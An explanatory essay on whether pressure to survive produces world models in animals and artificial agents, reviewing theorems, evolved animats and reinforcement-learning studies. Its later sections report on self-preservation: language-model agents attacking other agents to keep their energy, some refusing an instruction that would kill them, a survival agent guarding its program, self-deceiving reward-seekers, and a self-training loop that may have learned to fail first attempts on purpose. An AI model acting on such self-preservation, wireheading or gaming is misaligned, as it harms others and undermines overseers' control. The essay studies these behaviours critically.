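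A causal model contains more information than transition probabilities. Suppose a garden robot's state records whether it is raining and whether the path is wet. The transition probabilities give how often each combination follows each action, but almost any set of them fits both "rain makes the path wet" and "a wet path makes it rain". The robot can ignore the difference if only its goals change. But if someone puts a roof over the path, a robot that knows that rain makes the path wet can predict that the path will stay dry and that it will rain as much as before. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge of the world than adapting to new goals.

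Even so, the transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge. As Nayebi explains, the agent can use them to predict what would follow if it pushed the door, provided that its actions are interventions. It can't use them to determine whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed.

### Good at everything, or only in places

In principle, the original theorem applies even to very poor agents. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy has a failure rate of 0.9. If it maintains that rate on every goal up to depth 5,001, the error for P = 0.5 is still at most about 0.032.

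Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that such agents exist. They prove that if a policy isn't optimal, for any failure rate below 100 per cent there is some goal on which it does worse. Small weaknesses could add up. For example, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on one sub-goal does only 37 per cent as well as possible on a goal that repeats it a hundred times, and 0.004 per cent as well on one that repeats it a thousand times.

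This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it undermines the idea that a clumsy agent must have an arbitrarily accurate model because it can handle arbitrarily long goals. However, the proof covers only policies that choose actions using just the present state and the goal. That is a serious restriction, because an agent that has to push a door ten times usually needs to remember how many pushes it has made.

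Lu and colleagues therefore ask about one transition at a time. Their procedure uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and certifies the transition if the agent's choices are accurate enough. The error for a certified transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks as 1/n, which makes this limit much tighter than the original for small δ and moderate n. In one test at depth 100, the new limit was 0.67 per cent and the original was 5.31 per cent. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the new limit never falls below 0.031, while the original keeps falling.

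Another experiment used a maze with 625 cells, which an agent learned from limited experience. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. The agent could do well on one task while having a poor model of the rest of the maze.

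To certify a transition, someone must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. This limits one use that Richens and colleagues suggest, extracting a model from a capable AI system to check whether the system's plans are safe. If the system has accurate knowledge of only some transitions, the extracted model is reliable only for those, and identifying them takes independent knowledge of the world.

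### Information without a simulator

The theorem is about information in the policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It would also be a mistake to infer from an agent's poor choices that it lacks a good model, since it may have one and plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

The theorem also doesn't show that the model is compressed. An agent could meet the standard with an enormous table that lists an action for every history and every goal. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model consists of 2,000 probabilities. To estimate each of them with 25 tries, an observer might need 50,000 bets like the one on the door, and the table would need entries for all of these bets as well as for every other goal. An agent with limited memory would do better to store the 2,000 probabilities and work out its actions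 from them. Wentworth assumes that memory is limited, but this theorem does not include that assumption.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can see even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorem makes that last view exact for one class of policies. An outsider who wants to know how often the door opens still has to query the policy repeatedly and calculate the answer, so the policy is not a simulator.

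The observer still learns more here than from the theorem by Virgo and colleagues, which requires knowing beforehand that the agent succeeds. As long as the agent is competent, the observer can use the policy alone to estimate facts about the environment that they didn't know.

### Whether survival counts

Survival is a single goal that requires a system to stay inside its viable set at every step. The goals in the theorem are of a different kind. Richens and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The language has an operator for "always", but their goals use only "now", "next" and "eventually".

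Death also breaks one of their assumptions, that every state of the environment can be reached from every other, so nothing is irreversible. The bets rely on this because the agent has to return and try again. A robot can bet on whether a door will open at most three times in ten, but a mouse can't make the same bet about being caught by an owl, because it can't try again once the owl has killed it.

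An optimal policy for even a single goal carries some information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the goal of collecting as much of one reward as possible. They find the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural, and think reward is a more natural way to describe what an agent wants. They assume that every possible environment is equally likely at the start. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that differs between at least two states.

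For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or 2.3 bits per state. This is just enough to identify the best action in each state, and far too little to specify 2,000 probabilities accurately. The argument relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each of the 5²⁰ policies is best in an equal share of the environments.

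An agent can survive without being optimal, even if we treat survival as a reward for every living state. If a policy would keep an agent alive in half of all possible environments, learning that it does so in this one provides only one bit of information about the environment. The easier it is to stay alive, the less we can learn about a living agent's world from its policy.

The argument from survival is stronger if staying alive breaks down into many smaller goals. An animal has to find water, avoid predators and get back to its nest, and it may have to do these things in a different order every day. Meeting these needs depends on knowing many transitions, and the frog that had to find both salty and fresh pools needed more accurate perception for a similar reason. But the needs all serve survival, and no situation in the animal's life rewards it for getting caught at most three times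 in ten, or for knowing how often a door opens if nothing it needs is behind it. It would have to model only the transitions that its needs depend on, which is close to the "world model in pieces" that Lu and colleagues describe.

In their one remark about death, Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent that had to succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it, would have to meet their standard and would therefore need a world model. This might explain how planning, imagination and other abilities evolved without any special role for scarce food or a complicated social life.

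The risk of death explains why an animal can't rely on trial and error, but it doesn't supply the range of goals. Success also needn't come from anything the individual has learned. Selection can produce a fixed response that works at the first attempt, though many members of the lineage may die in the process. The link between warmth and low oxygen in *E. coli* is an example.

The 2024 theorem about changing environments may fit survival better, since it doesn't need many goals. A lineage that persists through droughts, new predators and colder winters keeps the same goal while its world changes. But the theorem requires an agent to do nearly as well as possible after each of a wide range of changes, and it assumes the agent knows which change has occurred, which animals usually have to find out. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that see only their own history, so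 any information about their world has to be in their memory.

### Environments that select for models

Whether a fixed response is enough depends on the environment. A table of stored responses works well if the same few situations keep coming back, or if a response that suits one situation also suits others that look similar. It stops working when new situations differ too much from the stored ones and are too numerous to add to the table. The system then has to work out what situation it is in and what response would help.

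In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Thane Ruthenis argues that the distance between a system's actions and its reward matters too. He describes the environment as a network in which each part affects its neighbours at the next step. If a system's reward depends on something it can set directly, it needs to know almost nothing else. If the effect has to pass through other parts first, everything that influences those parts also matters. A crab that retreats into a hole is safe at once, but whether a squirrel gets to eat the nuts it buries in autumn depends on thieves, frost and its own memory.

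Ruthenis concludes from this, more broadly, that a system under selection will tend to learn as many regularities as it can and then search them for the source of its reward, because it starts with no information about what that reward depends on. Even blind trial and error gives a system some knowledge, because the responses that survive are the ones that fit the environment.

The point about distance is convincing, though Ruthenis notes that some influences cancel out and leave a simpler problem. The broader conclusion is harder to accept because it doesn't account for the resources that learning and memory require. *E. coli* has also had billions of years of selection without acquiring anything like a complete model of its surroundings.

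Ruthenis's own account also suggests why learning might stop early. A system often finds something that correlates with its reward before it finds what the reward depends on. By then, the rule that pursues the correlate may work so well that a better rule would add little and never replaces it. The squirrel's lineage, for instance, could do very well with an urge to bury nuts when the days get shorter, without any squirrel knowing that winter is coming.

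## Simulated and learning agents rewarded for staying alive

To test whether the need to survive produces a model of the environment, researchers can build artificial agents, make survival or something close to it their objective, and look inside them for a model. They can't run the same test on animals because they can't rerun evolution. In many of the agent studies, however, the researchers either supplied the model themselves or measured the agents' performance without checking what they had learned.

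### An agent whose only aim is to keep its code

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a *survival agent*, for which death means a change to its program. The program is part of the agent's environment, and the environment can read and overwrite it. At each step, the agent's utility is 1 if its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility over a fixed number of future steps.

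The survival agent is a variant of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It starts with every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It then drops the programs that contradict what it has observed and plans with the rest. No computer could run this agent. It has a world model by definition, so the survival goal can only affect how good that model becomes.

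Ring and Orseau add a *delusion box*, a filter that the agent can program to change its observations before they reach it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and arrive as part of the observations. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to show a constant reward of 1 once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations correctly will make the box show something predictable, and will then no longer observe the world.

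The survival agent gains nothing from using the box, which changes what it sees but not what happens to its code. It also needs true observations to notice threats. Ring and Orseau find it "intuitively clear" that the agent will leave the box alone, except in odd worlds that modify any agent that doesn't use it. A survival goal therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its observations true, which a reward for accurate prediction doesn't.

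A reward for staying alive doesn't give the agent a reason to complete its model of the environment. For example, an environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restore it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. Ring and Orseau conclude that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, perhaps before it has learned things that would help it survive.

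They also argue that seeking reward can turn into seeking survival. Once a reward-seeking agent has set its box to 1, it can lose reward only if something changes its program. In their simple case, the environment can either leave the agent intact or replace it with a simpleton that always does the same thing. If the box also leaves the agent enough information about the real world, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. An optimal agent here already knows its environment completely, so this argument also assumes a perfect model.

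*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a different remedy for self-deception, defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. This works only if the model is accurate. The paper responds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than self-deception. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

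### Remembering a falling block

Simulated evolution doesn't start with a model, so it is a better test of whether one appears. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) adapts Beer's task with falling circles and diamonds. An agent slides along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid, whose left and right edges join up, and has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. Each block falls diagonally for 20 steps, so the agent has to work out the direction of the fall as well as the block's size. It has four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, and only three of their eight possible readings identify the block. The other five fit a small block, a large block or no block.

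Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of brain for simulated creatures, artificial neural networks and "Markov brains" made of logic gates. Each brain had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal ones. Evolution set the wiring and what each gate or connection did. They did 200 runs for each kind of brain, with 100 creatures per run, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

To find out what a brain knows about the world, they defined its *representation*, R:

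R = I(E;M|S)

E is the state of the environment, M the state of the internal and motor nodes, and S the sensor reading. R is the mutual information between E and M given S, so it measures only the information the brain has about the world beyond what the sensors currently show. If a block is equally likely to be large or small, the current reading fits both sizes, and the internal state indicates the right one nine times in ten, R is 0.53 bits. If the reading alone determines the size, R is zero regardless of the brain's state. A digital camera also has an R of zero, because its picture depends entirely on its sensor. So does Watt's governor, if we count its arms as the sensor.

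R and fitness rose together over the generations in both the Markov brains and the neural networks, and the Markov brains reached higher levels of both. Eighteen of the 200 runs produced a Markov brain that handled all 80 test blocks correctly, while the best neural networks handled 77. At the end of the runs, fitter Markov brains tended to have higher R, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

Among the neural networks that correlation was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that neural networks find it harder to form memories. The way they measured R may also explain the result, because they first reduced each neuron's continuous value to 0 or 1, which can only lose information. Their argument that this causes no bias is exact only for very fine divisions. Either way, the results don't support a general rule that fitter creatures represent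 more of their environment.

R measures information about the world as the researchers described it, using four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large, and which way it is moving. The brains held more information about the values of these features two steps earlier than about their current values. This short memory is enough to work out where a block will land. R doesn't show whether the brains could also predict what would happen if the creature moved differently, which a world model in the full sense would do.

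### What a creature can do with one bit

Marstaller and colleagues report, without giving the data, that no creature can master their task without memory. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) later measured how much memory matters in similar creatures. They gave each creature two sensors and at most four internal nodes. A creature with only one internal node can remember at most one bit.

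| Blocks to catch and avoid | Best score with one internal node | Runs that reached a perfect score, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| catch 1 unit, avoid 3 units | 92.2% | 13 |
| catch 1 unit, avoid 2 units | 75% | 22 |

A block three units wide can activate both sensors at once, so a single reading can identify it. Blocks of one and two units never activate both, so the creature has to compare readings from different moments. Memory is therefore more useful when the sensors provide less information. In tasks that needed more memory, the creatures evolved brains with higher *integrated information*, a measure of how much a network's parts do together that they couldn't do separately. Albantakis and colleagues also found higher integrated information when they impaired the creatures' sensors or motors.

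The same holds for the maze in Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues' (2011) *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, where simulated creatures cross a series of walls, each with one door. A beacon in each doorway indicates whether the next door lies to the right, but the signal disappears when the creature leaves the doorway. A creature that doesn't use the beacon can't exceed about 70 per cent of the maximum fitness, and using it takes at least one bit of memory. The best evolved creature reached 88 per cent, close to the 93 per cent reached by a hand-written controller. Use of the beacon evolved around generation 15,000. By the end, only one of the best creature's four internal nodes affected its fitness.

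Another creature, which reached 74 per cent, had something closer to an expectation. By default, its memory bit indicated that the door wasn't to the right. A beacon pointing right flipped the bit, which stayed flipped until the creature had started moving right.

Across 64 runs, the best measure of integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fitness. However, it measures how the brain works and doesn't compare the brain with the maze. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) studied similar creatures and reached the more careful conclusion that the *minimum* complexity of their brains rises with fitness. A very fit creature therefore can't have a very simple brain, though a creature with a complex brain may still be unfit.

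A creature's score in these simulations sets how likely it is to have offspring, and none dies for dropping a block or missing a door. In Marstaller and colleagues' simulation, each extra correct decision makes a creature 1.21 times as likely to reproduce, so one that gets all 80 blocks right is about 1.8 times as likely to reproduce as one that gets 77 right. Creatures with poor memories lose out to better performers, as bacteria with the wrong mix of types do, but they might have survived well enough without competitors.

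### A predictor that fills the gaps

Training a single agent can have the same effect as evolution. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) start from the observation that brains acquired their models as a by-product of pressures for survival, not because they were rewarded for predicting. They asked whether a predictor would appear in an agent rewarded only for its task.

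They did this by withholding observations. At each step, the agent receives the real observation with probability p. Otherwise a second network supplies a substitute, calculated from the previous observation and the agent's last action. The agent isn't told which it is getting. Training adjusts both networks to maximize reward, and never compares the substitutes with what the agent would have seen.

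In the main test, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and keep it upright. It still managed this when it saw only 10 per cent of the frames, and about half the time when it saw 5 per cent. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator and trained new agents entirely inside it. Some of these agents could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly, so the network had captured part of how the pole moves, though in one such simulator the pole came to rest at a slant.

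The network learned mostly about swinging the pole up, which is difficult, because balancing an upright pole is easy and needs only an occasional look at the real world. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network learned to predict the view after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left. The agent could get around well enough by relying on moves down and right. In a car-racing game, the network predicted bends in the road, but sometimes it predicted bends that weren't there, and it tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

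The agent did not develop a useful model of the pole when it could see most frames. Pressure to do well at a task produced a predictor only when the agent couldn't simply look, which is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that the general argument needs a condition.

Freeman and colleagues also explain why keeping a system within bounds may need almost no knowledge of it. Suppose a tilt x grows at a rate of ax, and a controller pushes back at a rate of kx. Someone who believes that a is 2 might choose k = 3 to make the tilt shrink. The same controller works for any true a below 3, including 0.5, even though the belief is then four times too high. Freeman and colleagues show that a controller designed to be stable in a randomly chosen model of a pole often balances the real pole too.

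The experiments measured the quality of the model, which is rare in this area. But the reward was a task score, and survival was only an analogy. The researchers also designed the system to include a predictor, since the second network had to output something in the form of an observation. A network with fewer built-in assumptions about the grid world performed almost as well, but nobody could interpret its predictions.

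### Rewarding a stable body

An engineer who wants an agent to keep itself alive could reward it for keeping Ashby's essential variables in order. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed this as a theory of how animals learn. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* summarises the theory, each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, is one dimension of a space. The animal's condition is a point in that space, and its *drive*, D, is the distance from that point to the ideal condition. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

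rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Food is therefore rewarding when an animal is hungry and unpleasant when it is overfull.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that seeks this reward is also keeping its body stable. The core of the argument is short. A learning agent usually discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ below 1. Adding up the rewards gives

Σ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

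The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the total reward is highest when the discounted sum of future drives is lowest.

Without a discount on later rewards, the animal would have no reason to prefer one route to its ideal temperature over another. Suppose it starts 4 degrees too cold. On one route it warms to 2 degrees too cold and then to its ideal, for rewards of 2 and 2. On another it first cools to 6 degrees too cold and then returns to its ideal, for rewards of −2 and 6. Both routes total 4 without a discount. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 3.8 and 3.4, so the animal prefers the first route, which keeps it closer to its ideal.

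Staying stable and staying alive can still require different behavior. A hibernating animal survives the winter by letting its body temperature fall far below normal, sometimes for months. A learner with a fixed ideal temperature would be penalized for each of those days. How much risk of death it would accept to avoid those penalties depends on the drive the researcher assigns to death.

The proof is about the agent's goal and places no condition on how the agent reaches it. An agent could use a predictive model to plan meals in advance, or learn by trial and error which action reduces its drive in which condition. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over long periods, with artificial agents that learn to maximise the same kind of discounted sum. In homeostatic learning, the researcher sets the ideal values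 and the reward gives the agent a survival-like goal, but the equivalence proof gives no reason to expect a world model.

*Artificial Id* (2026) removes the reward as well. Simple controllers steer a body in a world with a food source, and being near the food affects how long a line of controllers stays in the population. In the worlds where the body has senses, each controller has only 20 adjustable parameters and adds a correction to a built-in estimate of where the body should go. In one world the estimate is up to date and brings the body close to the food. In another the researchers deliberately let it go stale, so that a constant push no longer explains the improvement and local sensing becomes useful. The goal comes from the environment, as it does for bacteria. Selection for persistence favored sensing when the estimate was no longer reliable, but a controller can use its senses by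 reacting to present readings, without predicting anything.

### Scores in a survival game

Crafter, a two-dimensional game that the AI researcher Danijar Hafner published in 2021, allows a more direct comparison of agents with and without a world model. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while gathering materials and making tools. The game has 22 achievements, from picking up a sapling to mining a diamond. An agent's score is a kind of geometric average of how often it unlocks each one, so it can't score well by repeating only the easy ones.

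After a million steps of training, Hafner's DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and trains inside that model, scored 10.0 per cent, while PPO, a standard method that learns no explicit model, scored 4.6 per cent. Human experts scored 50.5 per cent. DreamerV3 later scored 14.5 per cent.

The lead of agents with world models depended partly on the details of the methods. In 2023, Seungyong Moon and colleagues reached 21.8 per cent with an improved version of PPO that still had no simulator of the game. They had noticed that an ordinary PPO agent already held some information about which achievement it would unlock next, and they trained their agent to strengthen that information. Their agent therefore had a small predictive model of the one thing its reward depended on. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Antoine Dedieu used a more powerful world model to collect about two thirds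 of the maximum reward, slightly more than human experts collected, although the humans still had a higher score.

Crafter mostly rewards achievements. Unlocking one for the first time in a game adds 1 point, while losing a unit of health subtracts only 0.1. Survival matters because a dead player can't unlock anything else. The Dreamer agents have a world model because their designers trained them to predict. Their scores are evidence that such a model helps in a survival game, but Moon's finding is better evidence that parts of one can appear without being deliberately trained.

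### Language models that can run out of energy

An agent built on a language model starts with a great deal of information about the world, learned from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed such agents on a 900-square grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple creatures competing for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1, while a piece of food provides 50. Agents can also share energy, have offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

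The prompt includes these rules and the fact that agents die when they run out of energy, but no instruction to survive. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other would roughly double that.

| Model | Attacks | Attacks when the prompt mentions a game |
|---|---|---|
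| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows the results after Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it is a player in a simulation game. They take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the original behaviour may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally mean that the agent has no stable goal of its own and acts out whatever story the prompt suggests. The figures are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

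In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone, and the prompt warned that they would die soon after entering it. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. Refusing may reflect a wish to live, but an agent could also reason that it would die before completing the task.

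Masumori and Ikegami think the survival goal comes from the training text, because people's writing about decisions reflects the habits that kept their ancestors alive. This is plausible, though the prompt's mention of death and its request for the agents' "thoughts and feelings" also contribute. They didn't measure how well the agents modelled the grid. The closest evidence is that agents in the same world collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby objects instead of drawing them as a map of text characters. The agents' grasp of the world therefore depended heavily on the format.

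*OpenLife* (2026) puts such agents on the open internet instead of in a grid. Each call to the language model uses part of an agent's energy budget, and an agent whose budget runs out counts as dead. The researchers organised six agents around their own persistence instead of a task, so the goal comes from both the design and the environment. They saw agents save energy, wait and change strategy. They call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The agents could also read about the project online, so it would be hard to separate what they worked out about their situation from what they read.

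### Training on whatever frees disk space

Language-model agents of this kind don't change as a result of surviving. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, tried to close that gap by training a model only on the actions that worked. The setting is a network of simulated computers, and the resource is disk space, which could hold copies of the agent or its training data. The procedure has four steps:

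1. The model, a small version of Qwen 2.5, explores the system and lists strategies for freeing space.
2. It writes code for a strategy and runs it, with up to three attempts to fix any errors.
3. If the attempt as a whole frees space, everything the model wrote along the way goes into the training data. Otherwise it is discarded.
4. After about 4,500 entries, the researchers train a new version of the model on this data, and the new version takes over.

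They followed three lines of models through 13 versions each, and tested every version in three separate runs.

| Training data | Space freed by version 1 | Best version | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything so far | 3.1% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| the three latest rounds | 3.4% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| the three most successful rounds | 4.3% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

Most of the first line's improvement came with its first round of training, which raised the figure to 10.9 per cent. The third line collapsed after version 11. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that its training data mixed successful but incompatible strategies from different periods.

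The models improved mainly by dropping strategies that didn't work and merging similar ones, which the researchers call "negative-space learning". This is a kind of compression, but it shortens the agent's list of strategies without necessarily making that list a better description of the computer.

The title overstates what the experiment tests, because the prompt also tells the model that its goal is to find and free up space for future backups. Nothing dies in the usual sense either. If an agent damages the simulated computers so badly that they stop working, the researchers generate new ones and the agent carries on. Freed space is therefore a stand-in for survival, although Dodgson and colleagues say they have eliminated such stand-ins. On a real machine, an agent could free space by deleting the files it needs to run.

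One of their findings may be a side effect of the scoring. In the first line, the share of code that eventually ran rose from 21 to 85 per cent during data collection, but the share that worked at the first attempt rose to 55 per cent and then fell to zero. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models learned to fail on purpose because error messages provide information. A simpler explanation is that a successful attempt that needed two corrections adds more entries to the training data than one that worked immediately, and all entries get equal credit, including the faulty code. Training on such data would teach a model to write code that fails at first, whether or not it learns anything from the errors.

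Dodgson and colleagues write that the agent adapts by building an internal map of what its environment allows and where the bottlenecks are, but they didn't test this. The best evidence for it is that the final model of the first line, trained only on Linux, also freed 15.7 per cent of the space on Windows systems, while the untrained model freed 3.6 per cent. Training had taught the model something that was useful on both systems, but this could be a set of good habits rather than a map. The trained model can't already contain the layout of each new system, because every system is different. The agent learns the layout by exploring, and its recent findings are included in the prompt. Researchers could test for a map by scrambling those findings to see whether the agent frees less space, or by trying to extract a model of the system from the agent's choices.
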